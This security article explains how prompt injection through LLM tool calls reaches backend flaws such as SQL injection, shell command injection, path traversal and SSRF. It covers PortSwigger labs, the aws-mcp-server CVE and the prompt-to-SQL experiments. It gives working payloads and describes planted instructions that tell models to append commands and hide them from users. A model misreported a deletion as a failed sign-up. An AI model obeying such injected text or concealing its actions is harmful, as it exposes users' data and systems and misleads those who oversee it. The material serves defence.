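# Using a language model's tools to reach classic web flaws such as SQL injection and path traversal

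## How language models call backend services, and four classic web flaws

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes text in reply to text. Companies increasingly connect these models to their other software, so that customers can type a question into a chat window and get an answer drawn from the company's order records or stored documents. These records sit in backend services, which are the databases, file stores, internal programs and other systems behind an application that outside users cannot reach directly. When a model writes the requests to these services, anyone who can influence the model's text has some influence over what the services receive.

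Backend software has its own flaws, many of them old. MITRE, the American non-profit that catalogues such flaws, ranks SQL injection second and path traversal sixth in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). A chained attack uses influence over a model's requests to trigger such a conventional flaw in the software behind the model. The attack is easier to follow if you know what the model does and what it leaves to other programs.

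### A tool call, step by step

A tool call is a structured request that names a function and its arguments. The model writes the request, and ordinary software executes it. According to *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, the model never runs anything on its own. For most tools, the developer's application runs the database query, network request or file write and returns the result to the model.

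Take an invented online shop that sells kitchen appliances. Its chat assistant has four tools. `look_up_order` finds an order in the database, `read_manual` opens a product manual from a folder on the server, `subscribe_email` adds an address to the newsletter, and `fetch_page` retrieves a web page when a customer pastes a link. Each time the application sends a customer's message to the model, it sends a description of the tools as well. This is the description for orders, in the format of Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*:

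```json
{
  "name": "look_up_order",
  "description": "Return the status of one order.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Order number, e.g. K-20417"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

The last part is a schema, a machine-readable statement of which arguments the function takes and of what type. Now a customer asks where order K-20417 has got to. The model has no access to the shop's orders, so it writes a tool call:

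```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "look_up_order",
  "input": { "order_id": "K-20417" }
}
```

So far nothing has happened except that a model has written some text. The shop's application reads the reply, finds a tool call in it and executes it with a line like this:

```python
result = TOOLS[call["name"]](**call["input"])
```

The line picks the function by its name and hands over the arguments as they stand. `look_up_order` connects to the database with the shop's own user name and password, since the customer has no database account, and comes back with a row. The application wraps the row in a message that carries the same identifier as the call:

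```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "call_01",
  "content": "status: shipped; due: 2026-12-09"
}
```

The application then sends the conversation to the model again, with this result added at the end, and the model writes that the parcel is on its way and should arrive on 9 December. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for OpenAI's models, describes the same process in five steps. A harder question may take several rounds, and the application keeps going until the model replies without a tool call.

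As Anthropic notes, the model receives only the schema and result of `look_up_order`, not its code. Even a model that is very good at spotting insecure code therefore cannot tell whether the function handles its argument safely.

The schema also offers limited protection. OpenAI recommends strict mode, a setting that makes the arguments conform reliably to the schema. But the schema above requires only a string, and a string can hold a fragment of a database command as easily as an order number.

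### SQL injection

What becomes of that string depends on the body of the function. Here is a careless one:

```python
def look_up_order(order_id):
    query = "SELECT status, due FROM orders WHERE order_id = '" + order_id + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Programs use SQL to communicate with most databases. The function builds its command by inserting the order number into a string of SQL. With `K-20417`, the query works as intended. But the database receives a single string that doesn't mark which characters came from the developer and which came from outside. If the order number is `x' OR '1'='1`, the quotation mark after the `x` closes the value early, and the rest becomes part of the condition. Since `'1'='1'` is true for every row, the database returns every order in the shop.

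That is SQL injection: input that a database treats as part of a command when the developer meant it as data. The repair takes one changed line and one extra argument:

```python
def look_up_order(order_id):
    query = "SELECT status, due FROM orders WHERE order_id = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (order_id,)).fetchall()
```

This is a parameterised query, a database command whose structure the developer fixes in advance, with user values sent separately as data. The question mark is a placeholder for the user's value. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, explains that the database would treat a similar input as a literal string and look for a record matching all of it. In the shop example, it would find no such order. OWASP strongly discourages the older practice of escaping, or adding special characters to neutralise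 dangerous ones, because the method varies between databases and nobody can guarantee that it catches everything.

Parameterised queries work on the assumption that a developer wrote the query. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, a study of how attacks pass through language models to conventional software, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) point out that this defence is not enough when the model writes the SQL itself, because the query then has no fixed structure to protect.

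### Path traversal, command injection and server-side request forgery

Security engineers use the term "sink" for the point where a program acts on text. For the order number, the sink was the database engine. The shop's other tools lead to different sinks, each with its own characteristic flaw.

In path traversal, a file name or path leads a program outside the folder it was meant to stay in. Suppose `read_manual` adds whatever file name the tool call contains to the end of `/srv/manuals/`. In a path, two dots mean "the folder above", so the name `../config/payments.ini` leads out of the manuals folder and into the shop's configuration.

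In command injection, an operating system's shell treats part of an input as an extra command. The shell is the program that runs typed commands, and in many shells a semicolon separates one command from the next. If `subscribe_email` pastes the address into a command line for the newsletter program, the shell can run whatever follows a semicolon in the address.

Server-side request forgery, or SSRF, means making a server send a network request to an address the attacker cannot reach. `fetch_page` runs on the shop's server, inside the shop's network, so it may well open a link to an internal administration page that no browser on the public internet could load.

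### Prompt injection

The simplest way for an attacker to get a crafted string into a tool call is to include it in a request to the assistant. For example, the attacker can give an order number with SQL in it, and the model only has to copy it unchanged into the argument. Often, though, the model would not make the call the attacker wants without being steered.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, whereas a jailbreak aims to get past a model's safety training. Prompt injection is direct if the attacker types it to the model, and indirect if the attacker plants it in content the model later reads, such as a web page or an e-mail. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, teaching material from a company that makes tools for testing web security, gives an indirect example. A user asks an assistant to summarise the latest e-mail, which contains a request to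 forward all the user's mail to someone else. The model then calls the tool that sets up a forwarding rule.

This works because the developer's instructions and the user's messages reach the model in one channel, separated only by special markers, as Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) explain in *Whispers in the Machine*. Training encourages the model to prioritize the developer's instructions, but no hard boundary enforces that priority. Tool results arrive in the same channel as further input. The careless SQL query has much the same flaw, since it also mixes commands with data. Databases offer a way to send the two separately, but language models so far have no dependable equivalent.

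Evertz and colleagues also tested the attack on two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models connected to Google Mail and Google Drive. They had each model summarise an e-mail containing hidden instructions to find a document with a password in it and send the password to the attacker. In 100 attempts with each model, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, and the two failures came from clumsy tool use. Those models are now old. When Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran tests in April 2026, simple override phrases no longer worked reliably on the newer models they tried. In TicketOracle, their test application for SSRF, success ranged from every attempt with one model to none with others. Builders therefore can't assume that an attacker will always or never be able to steer the model.

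### MCP servers

The shop's programmers wrote their four tools. Many developers instead connect an MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI applications through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic introduced this open standard in 2024, and SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes it as the de facto standard for connecting AI agents to business tools. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

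The exchange works as it does for the shop assistant, except that someone else wrote the tool code. The application sends a `tools/list` message and gets back names, descriptions and schemas. To use a tool, it sends `tools/call` with a name and arguments. *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification, requires servers to validate all tool inputs and implement proper access controls. The specification cannot enforce these requirements, and a developer who concatenates strings into commands passes the flaw on to every application that connects to the server.

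Whether an attacker needs the model depends on where the server runs. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* treats an MCP server on a website like any other web API, which an attacker can test by sending it requests directly. But many MCP servers run on a developer's own machine or inside a trusted network, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian observe that the route through the model becomes important there. The attacker cannot connect to these servers but may be able to supply a file or web page to a model that can.

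### The confused deputy

The problem of a trusted program using its permissions on an outsider's behalf is older than the web. Norm Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, described a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the folder where it kept usage statistics, which held the company's billing records too. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite the file, so the billing records were lost.

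Hardy traced the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority. It acted partly for the user and partly for the company, and it had no way to specify which authority to use for which file. Such a program is a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority gets to act for them.

Hardy insisted that the code for the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong only when the company later gave the compiler the extra permission. Something similar can happen to a tool. Suppose the careless `look_up_order` was originally used only by the shop's own order page, which passed it only numbers from a menu. Customers could not reach the flaw until a developer offered the function to a model.

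Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian treat the model as the deputy, which is a useful shorthand. Strictly speaking, the model only writes the request, and the application carries it out with its own database password and file access. The distinction matters in practice because developers can withhold that authority in the application.

Hardy's own remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. A user could then give the compiler only a file that the user was entitled to write. The 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol also distinguishes names from capabilities, in its advice for servers that give the model an identifier for something such as a shopping basket. Such an identifier "is a name, not a capability", and a server that knows who its callers are should check on every call whether the caller may use it.

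An order number is a name in that sense. The parameterised version of `look_up_order` is safe from SQL injection, but it will still return any order to anyone who knows or guesses its number. To close that gap, the developer adds a second condition to the query, `AND customer_id = ?`, whose value must come from the customer's login session and not from the model.

### The chain and its conditions

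A chained attack passes through six stages. Here a visitor to the shop uses the manual tool:

1. **Attacker text.** The visitor asks the assistant to show the manual called `../config/payments.ini`.
2. **Model.** The model matches the request to the tool that reads manuals.
3. **Tool call.** It writes a call to `read_manual` with that file name as the argument. The schema asks for a string, so the call is valid.
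4. **Tool code.** The function joins the name to the manuals folder and does not check where the combined path leads.
5. **Sink.** The file-opening function follows the dots into the configuration folder, with the server's permissions.
6. **Returned result.** The application sends the contents back to the model as if they were a manual, and the model quotes them in its reply.

The mistake that makes this possible is in the fourth stage. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reach the same view of the whole class: the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. PortSwigger likens attacks of this type to SSRF because in both, an outsider uses a server-side system to reach a component they can't access directly.

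An attacker who types a request directly can read the reply, but one who uses indirect injection, by planting text on a web page, does not see it because it goes to the customer who asked about the page. The indirect attacker gains only if the call itself does damage, such as deleting a record, or if another tool can send the data out, as the e-mail tool did in the experiment by Evertz and colleagues. Failed calls can also help an attacker. The Model Context Protocol advises applications to pass tool errors back to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. This is useful when a customer has mistyped a date, but the error returned for an attacker's crafted argument may also include a hint about how to fix it.

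These attacks work only if the attacker can influence an argument passed to a tool, the tool uses that argument without checking it, and the tool has permissions the attacker lacks.

Developers can sometimes easily remove an attacker's influence over a tool's arguments. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in arguments that the code already knows. If the customer has picked an order from a menu, the refund tool needs no order number in its schema, since the application can supply it. OpenAI recommends this to make tools more reliable, but it also improves security, because an attacker cannot corrupt an argument that the model does not write. The approach does not work for the link passed to the shop's `fetch_page`, because the tool's purpose is to accept a link from outside.

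When an argument has to be open-ended, the tool should not assume it is safe. A parameterised query, for example, prevents the string from changing the structure of the command. `read_manual` could work out the full path first and refuse any that falls outside the manuals folder. Neither measure depends on how the model interprets the visitor's message.

An attacker who makes the assistant fetch a page that any browser can open gains very little. The danger grows with the gap between the visitor's permissions and the application's. PortSwigger advises treating every API that a model can call as publicly accessible, and enforcing access controls in the application that receives the call rather than relying on the model to restrict its own calls. OWASP advises giving each database account only the access its task requires, which narrows the gap by reducing the application's permissions. If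 the account behind `look_up_order` can only read the orders table, an injected command can still expose other customers' orders, but it cannot delete them or read the staff passwords.

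## Command injection through a newsletter tool and a cloud command tool

A reviewer would probably worry least about `subscribe_email` of the invented shop's four tools, because it doesn't read orders or open customers' files, and most shops let any visitor sign up for a newsletter. PortSwigger's training exercise *Lab: Exploiting vulnerabilities in LLM APIs* uses a similar tool. A shop's chatbot can subscribe an address to a newsletter, and the subscription code passes that address to a shell. The tester has to delete a file from the home folder of a user called Carlos, using only a chat window and a mailbox.

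### Finding the tool and testing it

The tester starts by asking the chatbot which functions it can call. The model has a description of each function, and its reply lists password resets, newsletter subscriptions and product information. With a second question, the tester learns which arguments the newsletter function takes. Defenders should therefore assume that outsiders know which functions the model can call.

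PortSwigger suggests trying the newsletter first. The tester has no account, which makes password resets hard to test, but a subscription sends a message to any address they choose. Programs also sometimes send e-mail through operating system commands. The tester subscribes an ordinary address on a mail server they control, and a confirmation arrives. This shows that the chatbot calls the function and that the address reaches something that sends mail.

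Next, the tester replaces the part before the @ with `$(whoami)`. `whoami` is a harmless command that prints the current user's name. A shell runs any command inside `$( )` first and puts the output in its place. The confirmation arrives addressed to `carlos`, a name the tester never entered, so something on the server must have run the command. To finish the exercise, the tester swaps `whoami` for a command that deletes the file.

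falasi, a blogger who worked through the lab in April 2026, first tried the more familiar method of adding a semicolon and a second command after the address. It failed, because the model cut off everything from the semicolon onwards before writing the tool call. falasi had asked it to subscribe an e-mail address, and it apparently kept only the part that looked like one. User names have no such expected shape, and the model passed one with the same ending to the password-reset tool unchanged. The `$( )` form got through to the newsletter tool because the whole string still resembled an address. falasi also tried asking the model to run shell commands itself. This produced nothing, since only the tools have a shell.

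The chatbot's replies don't reliably show what happened on the server. PortSwigger warns that the model may report an error after the final call even though the command worked. In one of falasi's runs, the chatbot replied that the address was invalid, but the file was already gone. Anyone who monitors only the chat transcripts would see a failed newsletter sign-up. To spot the attack, they need a log of the tool calls, with the arguments exactly as the function received them.

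### Taking the shell out of the code

falasi's walkthrough includes a reconstruction of the faulty code and several attempts at repairing it. Adapted to the invented shop, the faulty version looks like this:

```python
def subscribe_email(address):
    subprocess.run(
        f"mail -s Welcome {address} < /srv/welcome.txt",
        shell=True, check=True)
```

With `shell=True`, Python passes the whole line to a shell, which interprets it before the `mail` program starts. As in the careless SQL query, the mistake is putting the developer's command and the visitor's value in one string.

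Checking the format of the address, as many developers would, may not stop the attack. falasi tries a common pattern that requires exactly one @, no spaces and a dot in the domain, and `$(whoami)@example.com` satisfies it. The model's own trimming let the attack through for much the same reason. Blocking dangerous characters is no better, because the developer has to think of every one, and some, such as the ampersand, are legal in e-mail addresses.

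The repair is to stop using the shell:

```python
def subscribe_email(address):
    with open("/srv/welcome.txt", "rb") as text:
        subprocess.run(
            ["mail", "-s", "Welcome", address],
            stdin=text, check=True)
```

Python now starts `mail` directly and passes it each item in the list separately. No shell processes the address, so `$(whoami)` stays plain text. A format check is still useful, because `mail` could treat an address that begins with a hyphen as an option. This flaw, called argument injection, also appeared in an MCP server for the version-control program Git. falasi would rather send the message through a mail library, which avoids the external program and leaves no command line to attack.

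The lab's newsletter process also had permission to delete files in a user's home folder, which it did not need. Removing that permission would not have prevented the injection, but it would have limited what the attacker could do.

### A tool that runs any SQL

Some tools are dangerous even when their code has no mistakes. In PortSwigger's *Lab: Exploiting LLM APIs with excessive agency*, the chatbot can call a function named the Debug SQL API, which takes an entire SQL statement as its argument. The tester asks the model to read the table of users, then to delete the user carlos, and the database carries out both statements. The tester doesn't need to slip in a quotation mark or a semicolon, because the developer built the function to run whole statements. Strictly speaking, this is not a chained attack, since there is no second flaw to trigger.

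PortSwigger calls this situation "excessive agency", meaning that a model can call functions that reach sensitive information and an attacker can get it to use them unsafely. A developer could find that problem by reading the list of tools. To find the newsletter flaw, someone has to read the body of the function, because the list would accurately describe the tool as one that subscribes an address.

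The repairs are different too. The developer has to take the debugging tool away from the chatbot or replace it with narrow functions such as `look_up_order`. If neither is possible, the tool should at least use a database account that can read only what any visitor may see.

### The flaw in aws-mcp-server

A flaw similar to the newsletter one was found in software that developers were actually installing. CVE-2025-5277, as it is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, is a command injection flaw in aws-mcp-server. This MCP server lets an AI assistant manage Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, by running AWS's command-line program. According to the security company ZeroPath's *Brief Summary* (2026), the server is a community project by the developer Alexei Ledenev, separate from Amazon's own MCP servers.

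Before the flaw became known, alexei-led's user guide for the project, *AWS MCP Server*, stated that the server validated all commands and that each one had to start with `aws`. *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025), by the security company Snyk, reports that the server checked that a command began with `aws` and that it did not directly call certain critical services. The server did not detect a second command after a semicolon, so the shell ran both.

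Stripped down to the essentials, the faulty call and its repair look like this:

```python
if not command.startswith("aws "):
    raise ValueError("not an AWS command")

# before version 1.3.0
process = await asyncio.create_subprocess_shell(command)

# in version 1.3.0
process = await asyncio.create_subprocess_exec(*shlex.split(command))
```

In the repaired line, `shlex.split` divides the string into words. Python runs the first word as a program and passes it the rest as arguments, so a semicolon reaches the AWS program as an ordinary character. The check at the top also becomes more useful, because the first word now determines which program runs. The listing of the vulnerable code in Snyk's report already contains the safer call, so it seems to come from the repaired version.

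### Reaching a server on a developer's own machine

Snyk first confirmed the flaw with a debugging tool, but this showed little about whether a real attacker could exploit it. The coding assistant usually starts a server like this one as a local process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, so an outsider has no network address to connect to. Snyk therefore delivered its attack through a file that the assistant would read.

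In Snyk's demonstration, a developer downloads an attacker's code repository and opens it in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. One file has a comment containing an encoded instruction, which looks like meaningless letters to a person skimming the file but which the model can decode. The instruction tells the model to add a second command to every call it makes to the AWS tool and not to mention this to the user.

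To set off the attack, the developer had to refer to the poisoned file by name with Cursor's @ operator, which puts the file's contents into the model's input. Downloading the repository or asking a vague question about it was not enough. This requirement limits the attack, though developers routinely refer to files this way when they want to change a particular one.

Nothing visible happens until the developer asks the assistant to list their storage buckets, the containers in which AWS keeps files. The model then writes a tool call that starts with the right AWS command and ends with the attacker's addition. Cursor shows the call and asks for approval. Snyk expects that most people would click "yes" because the beginning looks fine, but it did not test this on users or report how often the model followed the planted instruction. The approval step can stop the attack if the developer reads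 the argument to the end. In the demonstration, the added command only printed a user name.

### Affected versions and possible damage

The public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists every version before 1.3.0 as affected. Snyk reported the flaw to the maintainer on 8 April 2025. Version 1.2.0 came out the next day, and alexei-led, in *Releases*, described it as "security hardening". But OSV's *CVE-2025-5277* (2025) lists 1.2.0 as vulnerable, so users who upgraded only to that version were still exposed. Version 1.3.0, released on 11 April, removed the shell call.

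Snyk, which discovered the flaw, rated its severity 9.4 out of 10 on the newer version of the standard scale and 9.6 on the older one. The US government's database has no separate assessment. According to GCVE's record, the attack requires some action by the victim, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation when it reviewed the flaw in May 2025.

An injected command runs with the server's permissions. Snyk points out that on a developer's machine, it could steal the keys and access tokens the developer uses to log in to other systems. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian add that it could reach anything the developer's AWS credentials give access to, such as storage buckets.

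The project's guide recommended running the server in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own file system. This would keep an injected command away from most of the developer's files, but the server needs the AWS credentials inside the container to work. The recommended setup made the credentials read-only, but an attacker can still read them and send them elsewhere, as ZeroPath notes about a later flaw in the same server.

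### Who is talking to the model

In the newsletter lab, the attacker talks to the model directly, so they can ask what tools exist, read every reply and rephrase a request when the model trims the address. With aws-mcp-server, the victim talks to the assistant, and the attacker has to write the planted instruction in advance. The attack works only if the developer has installed the vulnerable server, points the assistant at the file containing the instruction, asks for something involving AWS and approves the call. Any one reader of the file is unlikely to do all of that, but the attacker can put the file in front of many people, and a successful attack runs the command with a developer's permissions.

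The type of application does not determine which of the two happens. PortSwigger's *Lab: Indirect prompt injection* is also set in a shop with a chatbot, but the victim is a user who often asks about a leather jacket, and the tester must get that user's account deleted.

Requiring visitors to log in, or limiting how many messages they can send, would slow an attacker who has to experiment in a chat window. Neither would protect the developer in Snyk's demonstration, who is a legitimate user making an ordinary request. Removing the shell from the tool's code prevents the injection in both cases.

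Ledenev has since changed how the server is secured. *Security Architecture*, by alexei-led, explains that the project dropped its command filtering, partly because piped commands, which feed one program's output into the next, bypassed the filters anyway. The project now relies on AWS permissions and on isolating the server's process. Those permissions limit what an injected command can do in the cloud, whoever wrote it, but they have no effect on files on the developer's laptop. The design also assumes that the person using the assistant is the trusted person who set up the server. The developer in Snyk's demonstration fits that description, but the attacker was the author of a file.

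Researchers and the project have already disagreed over what the project is responsible for. In September 2025, the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers, reported another command injection flaw in the server. An attacker who can reach the server over a network can exploit this one without logging in or involving a model. The project rejected the report that December. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) aws-mcp-server Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) made the flaw public in March 2026 without a patch. GCVE's *GHSA-FGMX-XFP3-W28P* (2026) lists a companion flaw in every version up to 1.7.0, the current release on PyPI's *AWS MCP Server* page. The Zero Day Initiative's only advice is to restrict who and what can interact with the server.

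## SQL written by the model: the prompt-to-SQL experiments

The attacks on the newsletter tool and on aws-mcp-server both worked by adding something extra to an argument. With some assistants an attacker can skip that step, because the model writes a complete SQL statement and the application runs it. Companies build these assistants so that a sales manager can ask for this quarter's best customers without knowing SQL. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues named the resulting problem in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*. A prompt-to-SQL injection is text that leads the model to write a harmful query, which the application then passes to its database.

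The researchers presented their prompt-to-SQL experiments at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2025. The work centres on LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular libraries for connecting language models to other software.

### From question to query to answer

LangChain's simplest component for querying a database, the SQL chain, answers a question in three steps. It starts by filling in a template with the user's question and a list of the tables and columns. The template describes the model as an expert in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and sets out four headings: question, query, result and answer. The model continues from the question by writing a query, and LangChain makes it stop at the result heading. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, explains that the model would otherwise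 invent some rows.

In the second step, LangChain cuts the query out of the reply and runs it on the database. In the third, it adds the real rows to the text and sends everything back to the model, which writes the answer. Reduced to a few lines, the process looks like this:

```python
def ask(question):
    prompt = TEMPLATE.format(tables=db.schema(), question=question)
    sql = model.complete(prompt, stop="SQLResult:")
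    rows = db.execute(sql)
    return model.complete(f"{prompt}{sql}\nSQLResult: {rows}\nAnswer:")
```

The code has two weak points. `db.execute(sql)` runs whatever the model wrote, using the application's database account. The last line then puts the rows into the model's input, including any text that strangers have stored in them.

LangChain also offers an SQL agent, which can run several queries for one question and read each result before writing the next query. This makes it better at complicated questions but gives an attacker more options. Pedro and colleagues read LlamaIndex's source code too, found its text-to-SQL component very similar to LangChain's, and successfully repeated their attacks on it.

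### Why parameterised queries do not help

The parameterised query that repaired `look_up_order` needed a command written in advance, and `ask` has none. A developer can still send the model's SQL through the same database interface, but this achieves nothing:

```php
$statement = $pdo->prepare($sql);   // $sql is whatever the model wrote
$statement->execute();
```

Neuron, a PHP framework for building AI agents, had a tool that worked in essentially this way. The tool passed any SQL it received to these two functions without restricting what the SQL did, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-67510*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67510* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists deleting or altering tables among the possible results, if the database account allows it.

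Older filters for SQL injection don't help either. They check for signs that a value has changed the structure of the query, such as a stray quotation mark in an order number. When a model writes `DROP TABLE users`, the whole statement is valid SQL, so it contains no such sign.

*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, nevertheless lists parameterised queries as a countermeasure, alongside read-only execution and output checks. Parameterised queries make sense for values that the application itself adds, such as the logged-in user's customer ID. Beyond that, they work only if the model stops writing queries, which is the first thing Pedro and colleagues recommend to developers. The developer instead writes a set of queries, and the model chooses one and fills in the values, as the shop's assistant does with `look_up_order`. The assistant can then answer only the questions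 the developer anticipated, which removes much of the reason for using text-to-SQL.

### Seven attacks on a job board

For their main experiment, Pedro and colleagues built a small job board with a chatbot. The database had one table of users, with names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers, and one of job postings, with free-text descriptions. The chatbot's database account could read every table and run any kind of SQL statement. They assumed an attacker who had a web browser and could use the chatbot and post jobs, but didn't know the source code or the database schema. The attacker could learn the schema by asking the chatbot, because neither framework stopped it from describing its tables.

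The team ran each of seven attacks 20 times with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023:

| Attack | Where the attacker's text came from | SQL chain | SQL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Chat, no restrictions in the prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Change a record | Chat, no restrictions in the prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Read out the users table | Chat, no restrictions in the prompt | 100% | 100% |
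| Write to the database despite a ban | Chat, prompt forbids changes | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data despite a ban | Chat, prompt limits reads to one user | 100% | 100% |
| Falsify an answer | Text stored in a job posting | 100% | 60% |
| Run an extra query | Text stored in a job posting | Not possible | 100% |

The perfect scores mean less than they seem to, because the team had set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to zero. This made 20 runs of one prompt close to a single run repeated. The team had also picked these seven attacks as examples from a larger number. The percentages show that a finished attack was repeatable, but not how hard it was to write. A collection of 361 prompts aimed at the job board, which the team later used to train an automated attacker, is a better guide to that difficulty. Of these, 75, or about one in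 five, carried out one of the attacks.

### Attacks typed into the chat

Three of the attacks required no trick. With LangChain's template unchanged, the testers asked in plain English for a new phone number for a user called John Doe, and the model wrote the `UPDATE` statement itself, so an attacker would not need to know SQL. The default chain works by design much like the debugging tool in PortSwigger's lab, which had been left in the chatbot by mistake and ran any statement it was given.

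The team then added rules to the template. One set told the model to write only `SELECT` statements, which read data, and to reply REFUSE if anyone asked for a change. A blunt request to ignore these rules failed, but a longer prompt that gave the model a different role succeeded every time. In the 2023 version, Pedro and colleagues had strengthened that prompt with a made-up record, under the template's headings, showing that the forbidden command had already run. The model's task was to continue text in that format, so it continued the pattern.

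Another version gave the model the number of the logged-in user and told it to return only that user's data. At first this worked. When user 1 asked for the e-mail address of user 2, the model wrote:

```sql
SELECT email FROM users WHERE user_id = 2 AND user_id = 1
```

No row can satisfy both conditions, so the database returned nothing. But when the tester claimed to be user 2, the model left out the second condition. The application had the logged-in user's identity, but passed it to the model as a sentence in the prompt, which a sentence from the user could override.

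### Attacks stored in the database

Anyone could post a job on the board, and the chatbot read the job descriptions when it answered other users. An attacker could therefore reach those users without being in their conversations.

In the simpler of the two stored attacks, a job description in the database contained an instruction to reply that there were no jobs. When a later visitor asked what was available, the model wrote an ordinary query that returned the planted text among the rows. The chain then answered that there were no postings. The agent did so in 60% of attempts, and otherwise left the planted entry out or listed it as another job. The SQL in this attack is harmless, and the attack affects only the model's answer.

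The multi-step attack does change the database. The attacker plants a job description that tells the model to replace a certain user's e-mail address, answer the visitor's original question, and leave the planted posting out of the reply. Adapted from the run that Pedro and colleagues published in 2023, a log of the agent's queries would look like this:

```sql
SELECT description FROM job_postings LIMIT 10;
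UPDATE users SET email = 'attacker@example.com' WHERE name = 'John Doe';
SELECT description FROM job_postings LIMIT 10;
```

The visitor had asked for descriptions of the jobs and received them. Once the attacker controls the address, they can take over the account with a password reset. The SQL chain is immune to this attack because it runs only one query, and the planted text reaches the model only with that query's result.

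*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* recommends letting people review the generated SQL in critical applications such as finance. A reviewer who knows SQL would almost certainly notice the `UPDATE` in the middle, but text-to-SQL is largely for people who can't read SQL.

### Seven models

Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks with six more models: GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2, and three smaller, openly available ones, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. They left out the three attacks that needed no trick, because these worked on every setup with the default template. Guanaco and Tulu made so many mistakes as agents, such as calling tools that didn't exist, that the team tested them only with the chain.

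All the remaining attacks worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna. On PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the multi-step attack changed the victim's address, but the model then either mentioned the change in its answer or kept repeating the `UPDATE` without answering. The team attributed these failures to the models' trouble with complicated instructions rather than to any resistance. An attacker who only wanted to change the address would still have succeeded.

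GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate and needed the most elaborate prompts. The multi-step attack failed on GPT-4 in the 2023 version of the study but worked in the conference version.

### Five applications and an automated attacker

An experiment provides limited evidence when the same people write both the application and the attack, so the team also searched GitHub for other people's projects that used the text-to-SQL components. They chose five, mainly by popularity: Dataherald, qabot, Na2SQL and two sample chatbots from one LangChain repository. They ran these on their own machines to avoid attacking anyone's live service.

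Two outside security analysts practised on the job board, then had up to three hours per application. They tried three kinds of attack: writing to the database despite the prompt's instructions, falsifying an answer, and using stored text to run an extra query. The attack on another user's data did not apply, because none of the five applications had prompt rules about who could read what.

With two models for most applications, this made 23 combinations in which an attack was possible in principle, and the analysts succeeded in 22. The exception was the multi-step attack on one of the sample chatbots with GPT-3.5, where the program sometimes crashed for unrelated reasons. The analysts found the multi-step attacks the hardest to write, partly because some applications truncated long query results, so the planted text had to fit within the limit.

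The attacks that failed are more useful to a developer. Dataherald's own code refused to execute write queries, which blocked both attacks that change data, so only the attack that falsifies an answer succeeded. Na2SQL ran one query per question, so an instruction in the results came too late to cause another. But nothing stopped that one query from writing to the database, and one query is enough to delete a table. In *Words Become SQL*, a later magazine article on the same research, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) contrast such limits with GPT-4's greater resistance, which they treat as incidental because it didn't stop a determined attacker.

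To test whether a model could do the analysts' work, the team trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, on the 361 job-board prompts and rewritten versions of them. It had up to 40 attempts at each of the 23 combinations and succeeded in 11. Nine of those successes were against GPT-3.5 and two were against GPT-4, neither of them a stored attack. Mistral 7B did much worse than the analysts, but it had few training examples and is a weak model by current standards.

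### LangShield's query checks and rewrites

The team's own protection, LangShield, is a set of four additions to LangChain. They run before the prompt goes out, after the model has written its SQL, and before the results go back to the model. Added to the earlier function, three of them would look roughly like this:

```python
def ask(question, user_id):              # user_id comes from the login session
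    prompt = TEMPLATE.format(tables=db.schema(), question=question)
    sql = model.complete(prompt, stop="SQLResult:")
    require_select(sql)                  # query checking
    sql = restrict_rows(sql, user_id)    # query rewriting
    rows = db.execute(sql)
    if guard.finds_injection(question, rows):
        raise ValueError("suspicious query result")
    return model.complete(f"{prompt}{sql}\nSQLResult: {rows}\nAnswer:")
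```

Query checking parses the SQL and rejects everything except `SELECT`. It stopped all the attacks that change data, including the multi-step one, and took 0.7 milliseconds on average. Its great advantage over a rule in the prompt is that its result doesn't depend on how the attacker persuaded the model.

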